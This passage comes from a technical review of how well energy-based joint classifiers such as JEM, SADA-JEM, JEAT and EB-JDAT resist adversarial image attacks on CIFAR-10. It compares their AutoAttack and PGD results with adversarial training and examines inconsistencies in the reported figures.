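| LAS-AWP | none | 87.7% | 60.16% | 55.52% |
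| SCORE | 1 million generated | 88.1% | – | 61.51% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million generated | 91.1% | – | 63.35% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 87.5% | – | 63.38% |
| Wang and colleagues, larger network | generated | 93.4% | – | 70.90% |

The joint models train only on CIFAR-10, so the fairest comparison is with the methods that use no extra images. JEM++ is 9 to 14 points below these methods, SADA-JEM is 21 to 26 below, and JEM is 46 to 51 below.

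Jiang and colleagues say their attacks use the L-infinity norm but don't state ε for these results. It is almost certainly 8/255. Their own model's accuracy under APGD-CE, in their breakdown of AutoAttack's four attacks, is exactly the same as in another of their tests, where they give ε as 8/255. JEM's 4.28% is also close to the 6.4% that Croce and Hein measured at 8/255. Neither comparison directly covers JEM++ or SADA-JEM.

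On clean images, the joint models are 5 to 8 points more accurate than LAS-AWP. Which classifier makes fewer mistakes overall therefore depends on how often it faces an attack. If a share q of the images carries an attack of size 8/255, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

JEM outperforms LAS-AWP only when q is below 9%. But the standard classifier outperforms JEM whenever q is below 43%, so JEM is never the best of the three. The newer joint models do better. Among the models without extra images, SADA-JEM has the highest overall accuracy when q is between about 0.2% and 17%, and JEM++ does when q is between 17% and 29%. The practical case for joint training against attacks of this size therefore depends on whether the AutoAttack scores of SADA-JEM and JEM++ are right.

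### How far PGD overstated robustness

SADA-JEM's robust accuracy is 14.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and JEM's is 3.0 points lower. JEM's drop is smaller only because its accuracy under PGD was already very low. If both attacks used the same images, AutoAttack fools JEM on 41% of the images it still classified correctly under PGD, and SADA-JEM on 32%.

For eight of the nine adversarial training methods, that share is between 3.5% and 13%, or 2.0 to 8.3 points. (For the ninth, AGR-TRADES, Jiang and colleagues list 52.56% under both attacks. This may be a copying error, since AutoAttack nearly always finds a few more adversarial examples.)

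PGD comparisons therefore make joint models look more robust than they are. SADA-JEM seemed about 11 points behind a network trained with the method of Madry and colleagues when both were tested with PGD, but under AutoAttack it is more than 20 points behind even the weakest of the nine.

For JEM, APGD-CE, a well-tuned attack on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, finds nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. In Croce and Hein's test, APGD-CE alone reduced accuracy to 7.2%, and AutoAttack's other three attacks lowered it only to 6.4%.

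Jiang and colleagues don't report the results of each attack separately for SADA-JEM, so the reason for its larger drop is unclear. If APGD-DLR was much more successful than APGD-CE, the cross-entropy gradients were probably too small to be useful. If Square was more successful than both, the model masks its gradients, and 29.63% is probably too high as well.

### Independent tests of JEM

Several research groups have tested JEM at 8/255 and found similar results. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reports 8.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 random test images. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the result is consistent with Croce and Hein's 6.4% on the full test set.

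The 4.28% from Jiang and colleagues is lower than both. If they also used all 10,000 images, chance can't explain the two-point difference from Croce and Hein's result, so they may have tested a different copy of the model.

The results under 20-step PGD are in the same range. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* reports 6.11% for the published JEM model and cites 9.29% from an implementation by Lee, Yang and Oh. Jiang and colleagues report 7.28%.

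These PGD results also help explain why the original evaluation was too optimistic. JEM-0 kept two to three times as much accuracy under Grathwohl and colleagues' longer PGD attack as under these 20-step attacks. PGD is therefore strong enough to expose JEM's weakness, and the original attack probably had poor settings, perhaps including the unreported step size.

None of these tests appears to include refinement, so the results describe JEM-0. Jiang and colleagues do not mention refinement, and *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* lists JEM as a plain Wide-ResNet-28-10, although it names both components of the defences that clean the image first. Refinement would not change the overall conclusion, since JEM-10 scored only 9.9% in Croce and Hein's transfer test.

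*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) also reports AutoAttack results for JEM, but they are weak evidence. The attack images came from a different network, a ResNet50, so this was a transfer test. JEM scored 10.13% at an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 12.75/255. Its L2 score of 26.56% is hard to interpret because the stated limit of 0.05 is a tenth of the usual one, and such a small change should barely affect JEM. The L2 limit probably refers to a different scale.

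Two other classifiers that can generate images were even less robust than JEM. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reports results for HybViT, which trains one vision transformer as both a classifier and a diffusion model, and SBGC, which classifies with a score-based generative model. Both have at least 95% clean accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered their accuracy to 0% under both norms. The paper's own diffusion classifier chooses the class for which a diffusion model best predicts the noise added to the image. Its robust accuracy was 35.94% at 8/255 without any refinement, well above JEM's. The ability to generate images therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier robust, and JEM's result doesn't apply to all generative classifiers.

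### Why JEM++ scores ten times as high as JEM

JEM++ was about as robust as JEM in Yang and Ji's PGD tests, but its robust accuracy was almost ten times JEM's in Jiang and colleagues' AutoAttack test.

A difference in attack strength can't explain this discrepancy. JEM's published PGD curve shows about 20% accuracy at ε = 8/255. If the curve for JEM++ is anywhere near that, its 41% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε would mean that AutoAttack performed far worse than plain PGD, which would be very unusual.

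JEM++ could in principle be more robust than JEM. Its clamped sampler resembles an L-infinity attack, so training on its samples might improve robustness to such attacks. But a large gain should also have appeared in Yang and Ji's own PGD curves.

The two groups may have tested different versions of JEM++. Jiang and colleagues don't say which of Yang and Ji's three versions they attacked. They report a clean accuracy of 93.73%, which is between the published values for the versions with 10 and 20 full passes per update, while their FID matches the version with 10.

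The mismatch is greater for SADA-JEM. Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.03%, which fits the version with 10 sampling steps, but they list an FID of 17.38, and no published version has an FID above 13.1. The number of sampling steps strongly affects SADA-JEM's robustness, so researchers testing it need to specify the version.

Even two checkpoints from the same training run can differ. Yang and Ji found that JEM++'s accuracy and image quality improve together for about 100 epochs, after which accuracy improves while image quality gets worse. They also saw brief instability around epoch 125. They did not track robustness during training, so it is unclear how much it changes. Xiulong Yang, the first author of the JEM++ and SADA-JEM papers, also co-authored Jiang and colleagues' paper. His involvement makes a basic mistake in running the models less likely, but it doesn't show which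 checkpoints they used.

JEM++ also differs from JEM in using batch normalisation. Batch normalisation can't provide the robustness by itself, because a standard Wide-ResNet also uses it and scores 0% under AutoAttack.

It could distort the test, however, if the network was still in training mode. The prediction for one image would then depend on the other images in its batch, and the rescaling might remove part of the perturbation. Yang and Ji cite work by Xie and colleagues showing that clean and attacked images have different batch statistics, so the effect could be substantial. Nothing in Jiang and colleagues' paper indicates that they made this mistake.

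A mismatch in pixel scale would fit the numbers better. JEM and JEM++ take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. If an attack applies its limit of 8/255 directly to these values, it changes the image by at most 4/255 on the usual scale. At 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 42.6% for JEM, less than two points from the 41.06% for JEM++. The results would be about this close if the two models were equally robust, as Yang and Ji found, and the attack on JEM++ ran at half strength.

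This explanation holds only if JEM's own 4.28% came from a full-strength attack, perhaps run with different code. It is a conjecture based on a numerical coincidence, and neither paper contains direct evidence for it.

The published evidence therefore rules out attack strength and batch normalisation alone as explanations, but doesn't show whether the cause is different checkpoints or a mistake in the test. Rerunning AutoAttack on the published JEM++ weights, with ε defined on the 0-to-1 scale, would probably settle this. The independent tests above cover only JEM, so the AutoAttack results for JEM++ and SADA-JEM come from a single paper.

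### Whether the original claim survives

Grathwohl and colleagues' claim covered a range of ε and both norms, but most later tests use only ε = 8/255, where JEM performs close to its worst. JEM kept over 40% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test at 4/255, but a reader who sees only the results at 8/255 might conclude that joint training has almost no effect.

JEM also shows some robustness under L2 attacks. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* reports 26.37% for JEM at ε = 0.5, while Augustin and colleagues report 40.5% for JEM and 0.0% for a plain network. The 14-point difference between the two JEM results is too large to be due to chance, so the two groups may have used different versions of AutoAttack or of the model. Either result supports the original claim that JEM is more robust than a standard classifier.

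Adversarial training outperforms JEM even at ε = 4/255, contrary to the claim that JEM can match it. JEM's accuracy at that ε is 42.6%, lower than the 50.23% that LBGAT reaches at 8/255. JEM can be ahead only at still smaller ε, where its higher clean accuracy matters more.

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* contrasts its 6.11% result with the claim that JEM's robustness is comparable to that of adversarial training. Grathwohl and colleagues made that claim about JEM with refinement, so the comparison isn't quite exact, and Croce and Hein's result for JEM-10 refutes the claim more directly.

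Later papers still repeat the claim in a general form. In the November 2026 preprint *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues write that joint training "has been reported to improve" adversarial robustness, citing the JEM and SADA-JEM papers. Robustness is only background to their study, which compares models that both classify and generate table rows. Their statement is fair if the comparison is with a standard image classifier, but it leaves out that JEM's robust accuracy at 8/255 is below 10%.

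### Whether the choice of norm favours adversarial training

Yang and Ji's objection remains: adversarially trained networks have an advantage when the test uses the kind of attack they trained on.

One can estimate this advantage by attacking adversarially trained networks under a norm they were not trained for. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* includes such tests, using AutoAttack for both norms. It also uses StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly. The diffusion models DDPM and EDM supplied extra training images.

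| Training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L-infinity, DDPM images | 63.28% | 64.65% | 4.88% |
| Adversarial, L2, DDPM images | 49.41% | 81.05% | 5.27% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity, EDM images | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial, L2, EDM images | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Adversarial, perceptual distance | 47.07% | 64.06% | 39.65% |
| JEM | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |

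Training for the norm used in the test adds 14 to 18 points under L-infinity and 15 to 16 under L2. The objection is therefore correct, and a comparison under a single norm exaggerates how much more robust adversarially trained networks are in general. But this advantage is much too small to explain JEM's deficit, since networks trained for the other norm still beat JEM by 41 to 45 points under L-infinity and 38 to 43 under L2.

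Those four networks are also larger than JEM and trained on generated images, which explains part of their lead. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the best network of JEM's size trained without extra images scores about 15 points less than the larger EDM-trained network does here. Subtracting another 15 points from the lead under L-infinity would still leave about 26 to 30 points.

The network trained with perceptual distance is a useful comparison because it was trained against neither L-infinity nor L2 attacks. Instead, a learned measure of visual similarity limits how much its training attacks can change an image. It still reaches 47.07% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 64.06% under L2 attacks, although its clean accuracy is only 75.6%.

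StAdv, an attack outside both the L-infinity and L2 norms, tests whether JEM's training protects more generally because it is not tied to a norm. This did not help JEM against StAdv. It scores 0.05%, which is effectively zero, since a single image out of 512 would already be 0.2%. The four networks trained for L-infinity or L2 were not trained for this attack either, and they score only 3% to 5%.

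## What adversarial training and energy-based training share

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better than JEM, and they can also generate images, even though their training has no likelihood term. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues generated images by starting from noise with the mean and covariance of one class's images, then changing the pixels step by step to lower the cross-entropy loss for that class. This is a targeted attack with a much looser limit on the size of the change, and on a robust network it produces recognisable ships, cars and birds.

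The same search on a standard classifier produces an image that still looks like noise. Many faint patterns raise such a network's "ship" logit without resembling a ship, and the search adds these patterns to the image. Adversarial training penalises the network for responding to them when they are added to photographs, so the changes that still raise the logit tend to be large and visible.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues put this explanation in terms of energy in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. Their formulation allows a direct comparison with JEM, because adversarial training and JEM training adjust the same two energies.

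### The two gradients side by side

The comparison starts from the earlier identity that the cross-entropy loss equals E(x, y) − E(x). Write x* for the attacked version of a training image x, and x̂ for a finished Langevin sample. Adversarial training minimises the loss at x*, so its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇ loss = ∇E(x*, y) − ∇E(x*)

Each update moves against this gradient, so the first term lowers the joint energy of the attacked image and its true label, and the second raises the image's marginal energy.

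JEM adds E(x) − E(x̂) to the cross-entropy. If both parts of the loss use the same real image, E(x) cancels:

∇ loss = [∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x)] + [∇E(x) − ∇E(x̂)] = ∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x̂)

Both methods therefore lower a joint energy and raise an image energy, but at different points:

| Training | Lowers E(·, y) at | Raises E(·) at |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | the real image | the real image |
| Adversarial | the attacked image | the attacked image |
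| JEM | the real image | a Langevin sample |

Standard and adversarial training apply both terms to the same image, so they don't determine the overall level of its energy. JEM applies the terms to different images, so it also trains this level.

Adversarial training can raise or lower E(x*), depending on the model's current prediction. In a two-class example, an update might raise the true class's logit and lower the rival's by the same amount. If the attack has succeeded and the rival class has probability 0.73, E(x*) rises, because lowering the rival's logit changes the energy more than raising the true one. E(x*) falls if the true class still has probability 0.73.

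Zhu and colleagues measured these changes over 50 passes through CIFAR-10. The updates lowered E(x*, y) throughout training, while the change in E(x*) fluctuated around zero. Adversarial training therefore gives a network a usable energy for images of a given class but controls the energy of images in general poorly.

### Where the likeness ends

Zhu and colleagues argue that JEM and adversarial training both leave a smooth region of low energy around real images. JEM removes spurious low-energy regions away from the data by raising the energy where its sampling chains end. Adversarial training lowers the joint energy at the points where PGD ends, which removes high-energy regions next to the data.

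New chains start much farther from photographs than an attack can move an image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the uniform noise where chains start typically lies at an L2 distance of at least 16 from any given photograph, while an attack at 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74.

Training JEM to tell photographs from its own samples also makes it slightly more robust near photographs. Adversarial training targets that robustness directly, and the network gains some ability to generate images as a by-product. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, JEM generated better images, with an FID of 38.4 against 60.9 for the adversarially trained classifier.

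Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, argue for a closer relationship. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who trained on diffusion-generated images.) A PGD step changes the pixels along

∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x)

where the gradients are now with respect to the image. The second term is JEM's Langevin step without the noise. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret PGD as a biased sampler that also pushes the image away from its true label.

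PGD and the sampler resemble each other only weakly at the start of an attack. If the classifier confidently labels an image "cat", the Langevin term mostly raises the "cat" logit, because that logit dominates the energy. The label term more than cancels this, so PGD lowers the "cat" logit relative to the others, whereas the sampler would make the image more cat-like. The two start to change the image in similar ways only after the attack has succeeded, when both raise the logit of the wrong class.

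For the weight updates, Wang and colleagues add and subtract the joint energy of the sample with the real image's label. The direction that increases JEM's likelihood then splits into two parts:

∇E(x̂) − ∇E(x, y) = [∇E(x̂, y) − ∇E(x, y)] + [∇E(x̂) − ∇E(x̂, y)]

The second bracket, the contrastive gradient, reduces the cross-entropy of x̂ with label y. If x̂ is an attacked image, this is exactly the update of adversarial training. If x̂ is the real image, the first bracket is zero and the second gives the update of ordinary training. On this basis, Wang and colleagues explain that standard classifiers generate poorly because their training never uses points other than the data.

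The algebra holds for any x̂, but the second bracket makes sense on its own only if y is the right label for x̂. That is true of an adversarial example, because an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A JEM sample drawn alongside the same photograph may well show a car, and the first bracket then has to counteract the second's harmful effect.

Following the first bracket, the consistency gradient, lowers the joint energy of the real image and raises that of x̂. If x̂ is an attacked image, this would widen the gap between the two energies, but a robust classifier needs them to be similar. Adversarial training omits this part of the gradient, and Wang and colleagues replace it with a penalty that brings the two energies closer. The likelihood view therefore accounts for only the other half of the gradient.

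### TRADES in terms of energy

TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training. It minimises the cross-entropy on the clean image plus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities for the clean and attacked images. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much that difference counts. Mirza and colleagues rewrite it as

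KL = average of [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*)

where the average runs over classes k, weighted by their probabilities for the clean image. PGD training uses only the energies of the attacked image, while TRADES compares them with those of the clean one. Early in training, the probabilities are nearly uniform and every class counts. Later, almost all the weight falls on the predicted class.

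Mirza and colleagues connect this to robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training makes a network less robust on test images. They tracked E(x) − E(x*) on the training set. Under PGD training, the two energies stayed close for two phases of training, then diverged steeply in a third, while the error on attacked test images rose. Under TRADES, the difference stayed almost constant and the network overfit less.

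They conclude that TRADES helps by aligning the two energies, but its loss does not require them to align. If the clean image has logits (5, 1, 0) and the attacked one has (2, −2, −3), the class probabilities are identical and the KL divergence is zero, yet the joint energy and the image energy both differ by 3. The closeness of the energies under TRADES is therefore an empirical finding about trained networks. Under PGD training, something else, such as the network memorising its training images, could cause both the diverging energies and the overfitting.

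### The measured energy gaps

Jiang and colleagues measured the energy gap between clean and attacked images for SADA-JEM and TRADES as well as for the three models discussed earlier:

| Model | Mean energy gap | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| PGD training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
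| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |

The smaller a model's gap, the more robust it is, without exception. Jiang and colleagues say that adversarial training reduces the gap, "thereby bringing robustness", and that JEM is partially robust because it partially reduces the gap. They designed their method, EB-JDAT, to shrink it further.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. Jiang and colleagues don't state which energy they averaged, but if it is the joint energy, as in their plots, the gap is the average amount by which PGD lowered the true class's logit. Robust accuracy under PGD depends on how often the attack lowered that logit far enough, relative to the other logits, to change the prediction. The two columns then largely measure the same thing, so they would correlate whatever made the models robust.

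The gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit in a network halves its energy gap without changing any predictions, so robust accuracy stays the same. A fair comparison would divide the gap by the usual distance between the top two logits, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. Part of the fall from 10.18 to 1.46 could come from a difference in scale.

A small gap is also neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for robustness. The two sets of logits in the TRADES example give the same prediction despite a gap of 3, while in the earlier two-class example the label flipped even though the joint-energy gap was zero.

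JEM's gaps vary more between images than those of any other model in the table, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 around a mean of 5.9. Its likelihood training seems to protect some images much better than others, as one would expect if the protection were a by-product.

### Does closing the gap make a model robust?

Changing the gap directly in an experiment gives better evidence than comparing finished models. Wang and colleagues did this by adding their penalty to PGD training. The penalty is the squared difference between the true-class logits on the clean and attacked images, which equals the square of the joint-energy gap.

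With 20-step PGD at 8/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 52.2% to 55.2% on a ResNet-18 and from 53.6% to 57.0% on a Wide-ResNet-34. TRADES reached 54.3% and 57.0% on the same networks. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.2 points on the Wide-ResNet-34.

This suggests that a smaller gap helps, but the gain over adversarial training alone is modest, at about three points. Wang and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack in this test, and a penalty on logits could make PGD's cross-entropy gradients less useful. They note that adversarial logit pairing, an earlier penalty that matched all the logits, turned out to be ineffective.

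Mirza's *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* reports that adding a training penalty called DER reduces both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that often affects networks trained on one-step attacks. This again supports using energy to improve adversarial training, but it doesn't show that matching energies would be enough without attacked images.

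Other measurements by Zhu and colleagues count against the simplest version of the theory, that a flat energy makes a classifier robust. They scored each model by taking half the squared slope of the joint energy at each real image and subtracting a measure of the energy's curvature. The standard classifier scored 6.97, the adversarially trained one 2.83 and JEM 0.33. They treat a low score as a sign of a good generative model, but a completely flat energy would score 0, lower than all three.

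Low scores may therefore mostly reflect flatness, although slope and curvature can also cancel. By this measure, JEM's energy is flatter at photographs than the adversarially trained network's, yet JEM is much easier to fool. The score describes the energy only at the photograph itself, but an attacker can use any point within ε of it and can raise a rival logit as well as lower the true one.

The evidence suggests that robust networks usually have small energy gaps and that penalising the gap can improve adversarial training somewhat. None of these experiments separates the effect of the gap from that of training on attacked images, which may produce both the small gap and the robustness.

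### JEAT and the early hybrids

Lee, Yang and Oh combined adversarial training with JEM in 2020 to handle both attacked images and images outside the training distribution. Later comparisons cite their work but don't report the hybrid's robust accuracy.

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), follows from their analysis. They first found that an attacker can ignore E(x) altogether. On a standard Wide-ResNet-28-10, an attack that only raised the joint energy left 0.11% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 0.12% for the usual cross-entropy attack. JEAT trains on attacks of this kind:

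1. Start at a random point within ε of the training image.
2. Take one signed-gradient step of size ε that raises E(x, y), and clip the result to the permitted range.
3. Draw a sample x̂ with Langevin steps, as in JEM.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy of the attacked image and increase its likelihood.

In the combined update, E(x*) cancels just as E(x) does in JEM:

∇ loss = ∇E(x*, y) − ∇E(x̂)

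JEAT is therefore JEM with attacked images in place of real ones. It raises the true logit at the attacked image but, unlike ordinary adversarial training, lowers the rival logits only at Langevin samples, which rarely lie within ε of a real image. Both this and the weak one-step attack could limit JEAT's robustness. Zhu and colleagues also trained an intermediate version, PreJEAT, which uses the joint-energy attack with ordinary cross-entropy. Its robust accuracy would help separate the two explanations, but they published only its images.

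JEAT reached 85.16% clean accuracy and 30.55% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 6.11% for JEM in the same test. These results don't support the claim of state-of-the-art robustness in the paper's abstract. IGEBM scored higher in the same table, at 32.19%, although its clean accuracy was only 45.06%, and the PGD-trained network that Jiang and colleagues tested is far more robust.

Jiang and colleagues later measured 28.43% for JEAT under AutoAttack. This is only 2.1 points below the original PGD result, so the PGD test was reasonably accurate. The clean accuracy and image-quality scores they report for JEAT are identical to those in the original paper, so they probably copied them. JEAT's clean accuracy is close to that of an adversarially trained network, but it is much less robust. Its FID of 38.24 is almost the same as JEM's 38.40, so adding attacked images preserved image quality.

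In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) trained JEM++ on 15-step L-infinity attacks with ε = 0.1. Their pixel values appear to run from −1 to 1, which would make ε 12.75/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. They report that training became more stable and that FID improved from 48.25 to 41.17 with Langevin sampling alone. The generated images were less diverse than those of standard energy-based models.

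They also claim better robustness, but they published no accuracy under attack. They argue that training on adversarial examples makes a classifier robust, and that the resulting ability to generate images is a sign of that robustness. The first part is plausible, but JEM generates good images and still has little robustness.

### WEAT

WEAT (Weighted Energy Adversarial Training) starts from adversarial training instead of JEM. Mirza and colleagues weight each training image based on E(x), which requires no label, and they add no likelihood term. They claim that WEAT matches the state of the art in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and exceeds it on CIFAR-100.

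Jiang and colleagues list WEAT at 83.36% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 20 points above JEAT's, but slightly below LBGAT's and 6.5 points below LAS-AWP's, which doesn't fit the original claim well. The network may be part of the reason. LBGAT and LAS-AWP use a Wide-ResNet-28-10, but Jiang and colleagues don't specify WEAT's network, and a smaller one would put WEAT at a disadvantage.

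The same comparison shows how much a robust classifier's images depend on where the search starts. Mirza and colleagues constructed starting images with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which training images vary, and WEAT's FID was 30.74, better than JEM's. When Jiang and colleagues started WEAT from the same kind of points as the joint models, its FID was 177.92. The low FID therefore comes largely from the starting images, and WEAT's energy alone is much worse than JEM's at turning noise into realistic images.

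## Joint models built to match adversarial training

JEAT and WEAT remained less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. Researchers have since designed two methods to close that gap while keeping the ability to generate images. Jiang and colleagues tested EB-JDAT (Energy-based Joint Distribution Adversarial Training) in their comparison of joint models and adversarial training, and report that it is about 10 points more robust than the best adversarially trained network of the same size. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Dual Adversarial Training (DAT) and reports that it is about as robust as adversarial training. The claim for EB-JDAT is more surprising, and several of the figures behind it are inconsistent with each other.

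### How EB-JDAT trains

JEM models an image and its label together. EB-JDAT adds the attacked image x* and splits the joint probability into three terms:

log p(x, x*, y) = log p(x) + log p(x*|x) + log p(y|x*, x)

Each training step handles the terms in turn:

1. Generate samples x̂ with Langevin steps and compute the likelihood term as in JEM, which lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the samples.
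2. Search for a high-energy image near each real one. The search starts from the real image plus a perturbation of up to 8/255 and takes five steps that raise the joint energy E(x*, y). It stays within an L-infinity limit, and a penalty called LPIPS keeps x* visually close to x by comparing how a pretrained network responds to the two images.
3. Lower the energy difference E(x*) − E(x).
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the attacked image with its true label.
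5. Add the three gradients and update the weights.

Step 3 is the new part. Jiang and colleagues reason that attacks move images to high energies, so training should lower those energies. Their measurements support this, with a mean energy gap between clean and attacked images of 0.89, compared with 1.01 for TRADES.

They define the energy of x* given x from the logits of x* alone, so their p(x*|x) is really the model's ordinary image density at x*. This has an odd consequence. If all three terms use the same real images and equal weights, which is the default, the loss is

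[E(x) − E(x̂)] + [E(x*) − E(x)] + [E(x*, y) − E(x*)] = E(x*, y) − E(x̂)

The clean image drops out, and what remains gives the same weight update as JEAT. Jiang and colleagues attribute EB-JDAT's advantage over JEAT to modelling clean and attacked images together, but their published objective doesn't support that explanation. (The cancellation is only approximate when EB-JDAT builds on SADA-JEM, which draws separate images for the likelihood term.)

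The methods still start from different joint models, and they search for attacked images differently, since JEAT takes a single step and has no perceptual penalty. These differences would have to account for a gain of more than 36 points under AutoAttack.

### What Jiang and colleagues report

EB-JDAT has two versions, one built on JEM++ and one on SADA-JEM, both with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. Its accuracies below are means over three runs. LAS-AWP is the adversarial training method with the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 in the paper's comparison.

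| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD, 20 steps | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.30% | 64.88% | 64.78% | 39.67 | 68.05% | 35.19% |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% | 27.42 | 68.32% | 35.57% |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% | – | 64.89% | 30.77% |

EB-JDAT scores higher than LAS-AWP on both clean and attacked images, which is unusual because adversarial training normally trades one for the other. On CIFAR-10, it also scores higher under AutoAttack than two methods that add a million generated images to the training set. One of those methods, however, is slightly more accurate on clean images (91.12%) and about as robust as EB-JDAT on CIFAR-100. EB-JDAT is somewhat less accurate on clean images than SADA-JEM and generates lower-quality images. SADA-JEM has 96.03% clean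 accuracy and an FID of 17.38 in the same tests.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the JEM++ version on 100 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It reached 63.02% clean accuracy and 32.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.90% and 24.52% for WEAT.

Training took 31.7 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card for the JEM++ version and 66.6 hours for the SADA-JEM version. Jiang and colleagues compare this with about 1,438 hours for methods that use a million generated images and 719,460 hours for the one that uses 100 million. They extrapolated both comparison figures from the time per batch. The second figure is 500 times the first, which matches 100 times as many images and five times as many epochs, so they seem to have assumed that every epoch covers all the generated images. If the original training runs counted epochs differently, the true saving could be much smaller.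 Jiang and colleagues give no training time for LAS-AWP or the other methods without extra images, which would be the more natural comparison.

In their closing discussion, Jiang and colleagues give EB-JDAT's robustness as 68.76%, but this is the result under 20-step PGD, and the same model's AutoAttack result is 66.12%. The AutoAttack figure also needs care, because an earlier version of the paper lists 66.12% as EB-JDAT's accuracy under PGD and gives 64.76% under AutoAttack. The later AutoAttack mean may match the earlier PGD figure by chance, or someone may have copied that figure into the wrong column.

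### Most of the gain appears without the energy terms

To find out what each term contributes, Jiang and colleagues removed or reduced them in the JEM++ version:

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | collapsed at epoch 41 |
| Cross-entropy and energy difference | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | no collapse |
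| All three, energy difference at half weight | 90.39% | 64.09% | 40.12 | no collapse |
| All three | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | no collapse |

The two energy terms together raise robust accuracy by 1.65 points. Even this gain is uncertain, because the run without them collapsed at epoch 41 of a planned 100.

Most of that small gain comes from the energy difference. Robust accuracy is 0.08 points higher without the likelihood term, which is well within the variation between runs, so the Langevin sampling that EB-JDAT inherits from JEM has no measurable effect on its robustness. The clearest benefit of the likelihood term is stability. It does little for image quality, since the energy difference alone lowers FID from 173.53 to 42.57.

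The first row is surprising. Jiang and colleagues call it "standard AT", yet its 62.96% is 7.4 points above LAS-AWP and above the 61.51% that SCORE reaches with a million generated images. If ordinary adversarial training could reach 62.96% while training only on CIFAR-10, in a run that collapsed partway through, the results of the nine adversarial training methods in the comparison would be hard to explain.

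Something that all four rows share must therefore produce most of the advantage over LAS-AWP. The rows share the search for attacked images, the training set-up and the evaluation. The search doesn't look like a strong candidate. It takes only five steps, lowers the true class's logit without trying to raise a rival, and the perceptual penalty holds it back further. Images found this way should be easier than those found by PGD, and training on easier attacks tends to give a network higher clean accuracy but less robustness. (Jiang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and chose five as the best balance between hard examples and the risk of collapse.)

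The remaining possible explanations are the set-up and the evaluation. A useful control would be to train a network with plain PGD in the same code and attack it with the same script. If it also scored above 60%, the problem would be in the evaluation.

### The attacks in the supplement

Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of gradient masking in their supplement, which covers the JEM++ version on CIFAR-10. They list the four parts of AutoAttack separately:

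| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.46% |
| APGD-DLR | 65.29% |
| FAB | 90.52% |
| Square | 70.72% |

Square, the gradient-free attack, is less effective than the two APGD attacks, as expected against a model whose gradients are usable. The other results are harder to reconcile with a standard AutoAttack run.

AutoAttack's combined score can't exceed the lowest score among its four attacks. The lowest is 64.46%, but the combined score in the ablation is 64.61%. Accuracy under attack also can't exceed accuracy on unmodified images, but the model scores 90.52% under FAB and 90.37% on unmodified images. Both mismatches are about 15 images out of 10,000, and the simplest explanation is that the breakdown comes from a different training run than the combined score.

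APGD-CE found adversarial examples within 8/255 for roughly a quarter of the test images, but FAB found almost none, and a different run doesn't explain that. FAB treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and steps towards it using the gradient of the difference between their logits. APGD-DLR also relies on gradients of logit differences, and it worked, so a fault in how FAB was set up seems more likely than masked gradients. Either way, the 90.52% isn't evidence of robustness, and AutoAttack effectively ran with three attacks.

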